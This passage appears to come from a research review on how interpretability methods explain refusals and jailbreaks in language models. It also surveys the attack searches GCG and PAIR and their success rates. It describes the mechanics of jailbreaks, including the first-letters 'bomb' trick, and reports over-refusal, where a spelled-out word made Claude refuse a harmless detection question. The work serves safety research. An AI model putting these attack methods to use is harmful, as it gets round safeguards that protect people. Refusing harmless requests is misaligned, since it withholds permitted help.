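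A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers read the texts that activate each feature and group features that play the same role. For example, three features might respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped if the model is writing an acronym, because only the initial D matters. Grouping takes a lot of time and judgement. *Circuit Tracing* describes several automatic methods but reports that none was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a newer method to reduce the work.

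### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output by a different route than the original model. Researchers therefore change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".

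*Circuit Tracing* also tested many pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence scores and the effect that ablating one feature had on the other. One layer after a change, the substitute model and the original responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew over later layers, so a long chain in a graph is less certain than a single link.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the intervention results is also guaranteed, because the usual intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer always match the graph. Researchers often choose the layer range with the largest effect, and push features to negative values instead of setting them to zero. Changes in the model's output are the most useful check, because the method does not guarantee them. But as with any steering experiment, they can depend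 on activations that would not occur in normal use.

### From a specific harm to a refusal

When Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write the advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the words activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. These feed features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features for beginning the reply with "I". Features that respond to the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant also support the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed three groups of features in turn and let the model write its most likely reply:

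| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, followed eventually by a warning |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant format | An immediate warning in place of the usual refusal |

In the first result, the refusal features weakened when the danger features did, which is good evidence that knowledge of the specific danger leads to the refusal. The warning probably returned because the intervention did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's reply. An intervention on the prompt alone can therefore miss a pathway that forms again once the model starts writing.

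In the other two cases, the model stopped refusing, but its replies were still safe. In the graph, the assistant and refusal features suppressed features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training the model to begin refusals with "I apologize" made the refusal override a warning that would have suited the request. A judge that counted every reply without a refusal as harmful would misclassify both replies.

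To see whether the same route exists beyond one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the connections between features across many texts. The basic weight between two features, V, is the overlap between what the first writes and what the second reads. Many large weights never matter, because they join features that are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* therefore adjusts each weight by how often the features occur together:

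adjusted weight = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is an average over the texts.

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a general feature for harmful requests and found features for particular subjects such as assassination, criminals and blackmail. Working forwards from it, they found refusal features. They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, in which several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for specific harms mostly responded to ordinary text, whereas features for harmful requests usually responded to conversations. They suggest that the model learns about separate harms during its first stage of training, on general text, and that later safety training connects these harms to a general feature that triggers refusal.

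The order from specific harms to refusal is better supported than this account of how training produced it. The adjusted weights depend partly on which features tend to be active together, so a harm feature could rank highly despite a very weak connection. However, when Yeo and colleagues turned down harm features in Gemma and Llama, the refusal features weakened, which showed the same order. The influential refusal features in Claude fell into several loose groups, which fits the evidence that refusal involves more than one direction.

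### How the first-letters jailbreak works

The jailbreak that spells "bomb" from the initials of four words delays this route, because no internal state represents the word until the model has written it. About 10% of the time, the model gets the first three letters right but then writes something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO", which supports this account.

Once the model has written "BOMB", features for bombs activate, but the features for making a bomb stay off. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals reach only about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct question "How do I make a bomb?". The model produces the next few words mainly by copying the request and following grammar. Lindsey and colleagues think attention has not yet combined the subject, a bomb, with the earlier request for instructions. They could not test this with the graph, which shows only active features, not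 why others are inactive.

To test what the model needed in order to refuse, researchers switched on a feature for making a bomb at the word "BOMB". This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. They had to set the feature to ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, so the intervention may have created an unnatural state. But steering with more general bomb features never raised the probability of refusal above 6% at any strength they tried. The difference supports the idea that the model needed to represent a request to make a bomb, not just the subject of bombs.

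Once the model has written "To make a bomb", its features for making a bomb reach about 80% of the strength they have when it is asked the question directly. By then it is in the middle of a sentence, and it rarely breaks off to refuse. One word later, about 30% of continuations avoid the instructions by turning vague and then refusing. After the first ingredient, the model nearly always continues the list until the clause or sentence ends, then begins a new sentence with "However" and refuses.

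In the graph, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence to produce "However". When Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero and froze the attention patterns, the model mostly stopped writing "However" but still refused, starting with "I" instead. When they let the attention patterns change in response, the model kept complying. The new-sentence features do seem to help start the refusal, but mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

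A change to the prompt also supported this explanation. If the model has to start a new sentence before it can refuse, telling it not to use punctuation should delay the refusal. That instruction made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and in the published example the model gave a longer answer with no refusal. This test is useful evidence because it involves no transcoder or artificial activations.

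The explanation covers only one jailbreak, and small changes to the prompt could affect whether the model complied or refused. Replacing "Mustard" with "Metabolism" in the list of words kept the initials the same but made the model very likely to refuse right after "To make a bomb". Lindsey and colleagues also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successful cases.

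### Comparing a clean graph with an attacked one

A single graph does not show which parts are unusual. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, built two graphs for each of 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B. One prompt in each pair was harmless and the other was an attack. They matched features between the graphs and measured how many features disappeared, how many new ones appeared, how much the graphs differed overall, and how far the strength of existing paths changed. They call the last measure path rerouting:

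R(p) = |strength of p under attack − strength of p when clean| / strength of p when clean.

The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and the final score averages R over the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph. If a path's strength rises from 0.4 to 1.0, its R is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The name is a little misleading because a path's strength can change without the computation taking a different route, and because the measure ignores any path that exists only in the attacked graph.

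Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.461 with success (p = 0.010), but with only four successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.189 to 0.722). The other three measures had no significant correlation with success. The pattern looked stronger among 11 attacks that moved gradually from a harmless subject to a harmful one, where all four successes had rerouting scores of at least 0.88 and all seven failures had scores of at most 0.67. But Wagle and colleagues had added one of the successes to this group after their keyword rule put it elsewhere, so the separation needs to be tested on new prompts.

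The larger problem is the choice of prompt pairs. One harmless prompt was "Tell me about cooking techniques", and its partner moved from cooking to chemistry to a question about explosives. The second prompt has a different subject, asks for something harmful and uses a jailbreak, so any of these differences could have changed the graph. Another pair compared "Explain photosynthesis" with an instruction to ignore all training, which did not ask for anything harmful in particular. Wagle and colleagues point out that two attacks about explosives had different outcomes and rerouting scores, so the harmful subject can't explain everything. But those attacks also started from different subjects. A better comparison would use the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak, as Kumar and Ahuja did.

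An appendix applies the method to 500 more pairs in which the two subjects were unrelated. The attacks succeeded 42 times, but the rerouting score was zero for every pair, so it could not predict which attacks would succeed. The paper explains that the score compares only paths shared by both graphs, and these pairs shared none. Two graphs with no paths in common therefore get the same score as two identical graphs. The appendix neither confirms nor refutes the original correlation, but it shows that the measure depends heavily on the pairs having related subjects.

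Another limitation is that the graphs connect features only at the same token position, so they cannot follow information that attention moves between positions. Such movement was central to both the refusal trajectory and the first-letters jailbreak. The main analysis also covers only layers 0 to 5. When Wagle and colleagues extended it to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute this to poor transcoders in the added layers, but the transcoders were also poor in the original range, explaining just 21% of the variation in MLP outputs at layer 3 and 44% at layer 5. They also cite how closely the corrected substitute matches Llama's output, but adding back the errors would produce a close match however bad the transcoders were.

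Wagle and colleagues set the three features that had increased most in each successful attack to zero. All four attacks still worked. They conclude that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, so that others compensate when a few are missing. A simpler explanation is that the chosen features did not matter, since they were selected for how active they became and not for their influence on the output. In one attack, only three new features had appeared, so zeroing three features probably removed them all. The published outputs were also only ten tokens long, so the test could have missed a refusal that came later.

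### Searching for the smallest circuit

Circuit discovery is the search for the smallest set of components and connections that carries a behaviour. The components are usually whole attention heads and MLPs instead of features, and the goal is one circuit that works across many prompts. Llama-2-7B has 1,592,881 possible connections at this level, too many to test every combination, so search methods look for a small circuit that isn't guaranteed to be the smallest.

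Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) compared two methods in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to connections. It estimates how much removing each connection would change the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the jailbroken answer, and keeps the connections with the largest estimates. Subnetwork probing jointly learns which connections to switch on or off, using a mask and a penalty for each connection left on. The first method is quicker, but it scores connections one at a time and can miss those that matter only in combination.

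The search used 100 jailbreak prompts, and testing used another 50. Each prompt had a suffix optimised to make the model begin with words like "Sure, here is". With fewer than 10% of the connections, the circuits found by subnetwork probing reproduced this opening well, while those found by edge attribution patching did so poorly. However, the published curves use a different measure for each method, so the comparison is inexact.

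To test whether the model depended on the circuit, Mehrbod and colleagues removed the 5% of connections found by subnetwork probing, about 80,000. They generated only the first token of each reply with this damaged model and the rest with the original model. As a baseline, they started other replies with a random token.

| Source of the first token | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, wider set of harms |
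|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| Model without a circuit found using one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Model without a circuit found using three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

According to the abstract, removing the circuit can reduce attack success by up to 80%. But replacing the first token at random produced a 30% refusal rate on the same prompts, so removing the circuit improved on that baseline by 50 percentage points there and by 20 on hacking and theft prompts. It makes sense that random replacement works, because the suffixes were designed to produce one particular opening, and any other first word can disrupt them.

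The experiment also doesn't show whether the circuit is specific to jailbreaks. Models often begin harmless answers with "Sure" too, so the search could have found the connections that produce that word in any context. When Mehrbod and colleagues let the damaged model write entire replies, it produced fragments such as "I cannot assist you are you are you are", and the output was nearly always the same. The model might therefore also answer "I cannot" to harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe.

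The paper did not test the model on ordinary tasks after removing the circuit, which it lists as a limitation. A detector needs that test because it would flag a prompt whenever removing the circuit turned an answer into a refusal. Without results on harmless prompts, we can't know how many of them it would flag. Removing the same number of connections at random would also show whether this circuit matters more than a random 5% of the network.

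## Causes that patching and tracing miss

A map of a model's computation, or circuit, is complete if it includes every cause of the output. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) test for completeness separately from faithfulness, a weaker property. They call a circuit faithful if it can do the task with the rest of the model disabled. To test completeness, they delete the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit left out a cause. But if the model fails, the circuit may still be incomplete, because deleting one essential part is enough to stop the task.

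An attribution graph's completeness score, described earlier, gives credit for each well-explained step. Its replacement score is stricter and includes only influence that runs unbroken from the prompt to the output. If an output token gets 90% of its input from features, and those features get 80% of theirs from the prompt's tokens, the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One example graph in *Circuit Tracing* scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Even perfect scores on both would not rule out missing causes, because neither covers inactive features or the reasons for the attention patterns.

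### Computation outside the features

An error node feeds later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing a path backwards stops when it reaches one. *Circuit Tracing* gives an extreme example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for a password-stealing macro written with scrambled letters and capitals. The graph contained refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not find what had activated those features. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Attackers often disguise their requests, so features may give the poorest explanations for the prompts where an explanation is most needed.

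Error nodes can carry computation that the model depends on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes circuits of sparse features for a grammar task in a small model. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, even with every interpretable feature still in place.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an April 2025 case in which a graph led researchers to a real discovery but not to its cause. The prompt spelled out "B O M B", then told Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. The model refused. The researchers had chosen this prompt to compare with the first-letters jailbreak, and expected the spelling to push the model slightly towards compliance.

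At first the graph looked familiar. The letters activated features for bombs, which activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which led to "I". But the researchers found no features for making a bomb, although these had been important when the model refused a direct request. The word "make" had only a weak influence. If it hardly mattered, replacing it with "detect" should still produce a refusal, and it did. The model even wrote that it does not give advice about creating explosives, which nobody had asked for. The published replies to this and related prompts were:

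| How the prompt gave the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| "bomb" | Refused | Answered |
| Initials of four words | Began to comply, then refused | Answered |
| "B O M B" | Refused | Refused |

Only the spaced-out spelling made the model refuse the harmless question. The original reply did not reveal this, because one would expect a refusal when someone asks how to make a bomb. Anthropic reports that tests of the model's replies confirmed the increase in refusals, but gives no rates.

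A second graph helped explain why the model wrote "creating". The word came from bomb features combined with features for naming something harmful to refuse. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the phrase became "bomb detection", which described the request correctly. The model had started to refuse, and it seems to have then filled in something plausible to refuse.

Neither graph explains why the harmful-request features became active. The bomb features cannot be the whole reason. One of them fed several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which the model answered. Tracing back from the earliest harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. The researchers speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support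 this.

They also had to correct some misleading feature labels. Examples from a public dataset suggested that a few features in the graph were about making bombs, which would have undermined the main finding, but tests on more varied prompts showed that they were not. One of these features responded more strongly to a request for a meme about a bomb emoji than to "How to make a bomb". Labeling features from poor examples can therefore make a graph appear to contain a cause that is not there.

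Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but the 30-million-feature one for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Another remedy is to trace the MLPs' own neurons, which need no reconstruction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that earlier work needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour on similar tasks, so the result seems to depend heavily on the model or the attribution method.

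*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason to consider neurons. It found that replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than using any of the neuron-based substitutes did, even one with a larger reconstruction error. However, *Circuit Tracing* found that neurons did much worse than transcoders on its measures of interpretability and graph quality. A graph of neurons may leave less out but be harder to read.

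### Why the model attended where it did

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. *Circuit Tracing* illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model had chosen 1945 over 1776 and 1865. This gap matters for safety. The first-letters jailbreak seemed to work because attention had not yet combined the idea of a bomb with the request for instructions.

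Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention through pairs of features. A head's attention score depends on the activation at the position that is looking and the activation at the position it looks at. If both activations are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

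Here aᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at the looking position, bⱼ is the strength of feature *j* at the other position, fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Suppose a feature for answering a multiple-choice question has strength 2 at the end of the prompt, a "correct answer" feature has strength 3 at option B, and the head gives this pair a weight of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for B. If B's total score is 3 and the other two options score 0, B gets e³ / (e³ + 2), or about 91%, of the attention divided among the three.

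Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each link in the graph. This is impractical with ordinary transcoder graphs because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer of attention. The drawback is that links through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

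In the multiple-choice example, a small group of heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a choice. To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, which changed the model's answer. They could not fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

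The method can also correct a reasonable guess about how a model works. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attention heads responded when an object and a colour matched, and others when they clashed. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seemed to use these heads rather than first recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the heads' inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

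A large term in an attention score does not always affect where a head attends, because attention depends on how each position's score compares with the others. For example, adding 3 to every position's score would leave the attention pattern unchanged. Explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require explaining why it did not attend to the others, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

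Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention without a trained dictionary. Their method, ACC++, splits each head's matrix into channels, each of which reads one direction at the looking position and another at the position it looks at. It then works backwards from a head that attended to a particular token:

1. List what each earlier component wrote into each channel.
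2. Estimate how much each of these contributions increased the head's attention to the token.
3. Remove the contributions one at a time, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
4. Keep the removed contributions as causes, and repeat the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

Building the whole graph takes only one run of the model. On a task where Gemma-2 2B had to choose between two names, the graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 links, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. A language model wrote descriptions of the contributions, and a judge tested whether each description fit the text that most activated its contribution better than it fit random text. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions passed, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B. Passing shows only that a description is better than chance.

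ACC++ also has limitations. It can identify an MLP that influenced a head's attention, but not what caused the MLP to have that influence. It stops removing contributions once attention falls below the threshold, so it may miss other contributions that were just as necessary. Franco and colleagues tested it on names, pronouns, years and simple facts, so its value for explaining refusals is uncertain.

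### Features that matter because they are inactive

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline questions, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. If a name is familiar enough to cause this suppression but the model does not know the fact in question, it may give a false answer. The suppressed features are part of the explanation, but an attribution graph omits them because it contains only active features.

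Averaging over many texts can also miss suppression between features. *Circuit Tracing* adjusts the weight of the connection between two features by multiplying it by how often they are active together. If one feature always fully suppresses the other, they are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the suppression is.

The best-tested remedy is to compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active in only one. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method requires a suitable second prompt, but they also suggest one that would not, which is to search for features that a single ablation would activate.

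The plain version of a harmful request is a natural prompt to compare with its jailbreak. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) made this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. All of the top 25 features its method selected were weaker under the jailbreak. Only six were active on any of the jailbreak prompts in the training data, so a graph of the jailbreak alone would have omitted most of the 25.

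A feature can be inactive because nothing activates it or because other features suppress it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, propose a score for finding suppressed safety features:

CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality.

Drive measures how closely the residual stream matches the direction that activates the feature. Suppression adds up the negative influence of other active features. The z means each is measured in standard deviations from the average. Criticality is the share of refusals that become compliance when the feature is set to zero on prompts where it is active.

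To test whether jailbreaks suppress these features, Swain and Dutta used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until they succeeded. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fell from an activation of 59.6 to 11.9, while the suppression acting on it rose fourfold. They then left the refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activations of the suppressing features by eight. This lowered the target features by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 6% and 5% for random features from the same layers. The result supports the idea that suppression plays a causal role, although multiplying activations by eight may put the model in states it would not normally enter.

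The score's first two terms, drive and suppression, overlap because suppressors act through the residual stream, so the measure of drive already includes their effect. The product of the two terms can also be high when both are below average. A feature 1.5 standard deviations below average on both gets (−1.5) × (−1.5) = 2.25 from these terms, the same as a feature 1.5 above average on both. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a feature is strongly suppressed.

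Restoring a single suppressed feature on a jailbroken prompt rarely brought back the refusal. Comparing prompts can therefore identify a feature whose loss matters without identifying everything required for refusal.

### Backup causes

If either of two paths is enough to trigger a refusal, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, although together they are the entire cause. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, both paths are needed, and in an ADDER gate, each contributes part of the effect. If the full effect is 1 and the two paths in the ADDER gate contribute equally, the tests give:

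| Gate | Effect lost by removing one path | Effect lost by removing both | Effect gained by restoring one path when both are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Most automated circuit searches test paths by removing them, so they handle OR gates badly. In an OR gate, either of two paths is enough to produce the output, so removing only one doesn't change it. A method that scores each path separately, such as edge attribution patching, therefore misses both. A search that deletes unimportant paths as it goes finds one. It deletes the first path because removing it has no effect, which makes the second path essential. Testing the paths in the opposite order would keep the first instead. Either circuit is faithful but incomplete, and two runs of the same search may identify different causes.

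Chen and colleagues address this problem by searching for connections with both removal and restoration. They classify connections found only by removal as AND gates, those found only by restoration as OR gates, and those found by both as ADDER gates. This requires much less computation than testing every combination.

Tests of the combined search on GPT-2 Small used three standard tasks involving names, years and grammar. Deleting the circuits it found harmed performance more than deleting circuits of the same size found by removal alone. Both kinds of circuit did the tasks about equally well by themselves, so a test of faithfulness would not have revealed the difference. In the circuit for choosing names, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

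The labels depend on how strict each search is. If the removal search keeps too many connections, some ADDER gates will look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues address this by making both searches keep the same number of connections, which works reasonably well but is partly a convention.

Both tests can also miss causes that act through combinations of AND and OR gates. Suppose a model refuses if signals A and B are both present, or if C and D are. Removing one signal when all four are present still leaves a complete pair, and restoring one when none are present does not complete a pair. All four signals therefore score zero on both tests, and only a test that changes several at once can find them.

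Some backups take over only after the main cause is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate. The paper also found that late MLPs normally reduce the score of the most likely token. If they reduce it less when an earlier layer is disabled, the output can recover without any component taking over that layer's role.

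*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how Pythia-1B compensates for the removal of individual attention heads, using a million tokens. If a head directly adds 2 to a token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this pattern, though the compensation was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them to compensate. At least some of the compensation must therefore come from something simpler than a backup component, such as the final rescaling of the residual stream.

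Freezing the rest of a model can reveal that other parts were compensating for an intervention. Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs to between 3% and 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads to stop it from copying a name from earlier in a text. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without the freezing, later heads compensated by attending to the name when earlier ones stopped.

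The evidence for backups in refusal is more mixed. Prakash and colleagues found features that switched on after they removed others, many of them at the marker that opens every text. To see what these features do, they turned them up at that marker on harmless requests. Gemma began to describe meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher settings refused to discuss it. This suggests that at least some of Gemma's supposed backups can promote refusal. The evidence for Llama is much weaker, since the model only produced garbled sentences containing the word "no".

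When an ablation changes nothing, a backup may have compensated, or the removed part may never have mattered. The second explanation is a likely reason why zeroing three features failed to stop the attacks in Wagle and colleagues' paired graphs. To show that a backup exists, researchers need to identify the other path and show that removing both paths has an effect that removing either one alone does not.

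### When the substitute works differently

A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs accurately without being mechanistically faithful, that is, without using the same mechanism as the MLP. A graph built from it may then include causes that the original model does not use and omit ones that it does.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how the two can come apart. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

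yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Each output depends only on its own input. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network, but repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced all three ones together. Training rewards having few active features, so one memorised feature was cheaper than three general ones. The original network had not memorised anything.

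Suppose the memorised feature produces each of the first three outputs as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On the repeated input, this correctly gives 1. If x₂ falls to 0.8, the original network's first output stays at 1, but the transcoder's falls to 0.8. A graph of the transcoder would therefore show the second input influencing the first output, although the original network has no such connection.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This largely removed the memorised feature in the toy example. He presents the work as preliminary, and notes that a transcoder might meet this training objective without reproducing the original's mechanism, and that a perfect match may not be desirable in real models.

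Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one on a small network with a known mechanism and found that it could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones. Because a feature can write to many later layers, an early feature can supply the final result directly, without activating a feature for the intermediate step. The transcoder still reproduces the network's behaviour, but the missing step could be the one that someone needs when monitoring a model for the states that precede an unsafe output.

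Larger dictionaries may not fix this. In *Circuit Tracing*, substitutes with larger dictionaries tended to predict the size of an intervention's effects less accurately, so better reconstruction of the activations did not guarantee better predictions about interventions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the substitute to a model organism in biology, which can teach researchers about another species only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Interventions on the original model provide a partly independent check on this likeness, because a badly wrong graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original. But experiments like swapping Texas features for California ones test only features researchers have already found, so they cannot reveal a cause outside the graph.

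## Searching for inputs that make the model fail

The claim that a chat model is safe covers every input a user could give it. An iterative adversarial attack searches for a counterexample, an input that leads to a harmful reply, by changing a starting input step by step.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the problem as

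find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1,

where P is a prompt, R is the model's response, and the judge returns 1 for a harmful response. Because one prompt can get different replies, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, look for the prompt with the highest expected score from the judge. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, this is the prompt most likely to produce a harmful reply. In the terms used earlier, the attacker is looking for text that puts the model in a predecessor state with a high H(*s*).

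Nobody can try every input, so an attack needs a measure of progress to decide which changes to keep.

### Raising the probability of an agreeing phrase

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, which usually looks like nonsense. Its measure of progress is the probability that the reply will begin with an agreeing phrase, such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request:

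loss = −log p(agreeing phrase | request and suffix).

If the phrase had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability would be 0.36 and the loss would be 1.02.

In each round, GCG uses the slope of the loss to estimate how much each possible single-token replacement would lower the loss. The estimate is first-order, as in attribution patching, so GCG then runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

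The choice of target phrase reflects a guess about which model states lead to harm. Zou and colleagues expected that once a model had begun to agree, it would be in a "mode" in which it went on to answer. They did not target a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model might be far more likely to give a different one. Targeting only the word "Sure" could also fail, since a suffix that asked for a joke instead would make that word likely too. Restating the request in the target phrase reduces this problem.

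Zou and colleagues also optimised one suffix against many requests and several open models at once. Such suffixes often worked on closed models too, whose internals the attackers could not see. In 2023 the suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

Those models are now out of date, but search methods have become stronger. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write and test new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing algorithm got 19 of 40 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons past it, and the agents' best got 32. In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms to make unrelated models output random target tokens. One of these algorithms succeeded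 in 100% of attempts against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist hidden instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known techniques.

### Rewriting the prompt after each refusal

GCG needs the model's gradients, which only someone with access to its weights can compute. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method that Chao and colleagues introduced, needs only the model's replies. It works in four steps:

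1. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to obtain a particular harmful answer.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a success.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, considers what to improve, and writes another prompt.

The attacker model is given the whole history of the attempt, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target. The prompts are in ordinary language and use logical arguments, appeals to authority or role-play.

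On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B and never against Claude 2. Its successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average. GCG succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna, using about 256,000 queries per request.

In PAIR, the attacker model improves its prompts within a conversation but does not learn from one attack to the next. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to update the attacker model's weights according to how well its prompts scored. Another of their attacks keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model to generate variations on the better ones. They generally recommend these ways of searching over text because they still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable.

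### How the target phrase and the judge shape the results

GCG can reach its target, a phrase agreeing to the request, without making the model produce harmful output. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, a suffix gave this phrase a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then continued harmlessly.

They replaced the fixed phrase with the judge's score. Their version samples several replies and changes the suffix to make the more harmful replies more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. The table compares GCG's success rates with each target on 200 harmful requests. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to produce nonsense when it starts to generate harmful content.

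| Model | Fixed agreeing phrase | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

Ordinary GCG almost never jailbroke the defended model, but the success rate reached 50% on a subset of requests when the search started from harmful replies that had already worked on the undefended model.

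The fixed phrase seems to have limited GCG more than its way of proposing changes did. On Llama 3 8B, random changes selected using the new target did much better than gradient-guided changes selected using the fixed phrase. The new search also found some replies that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer.

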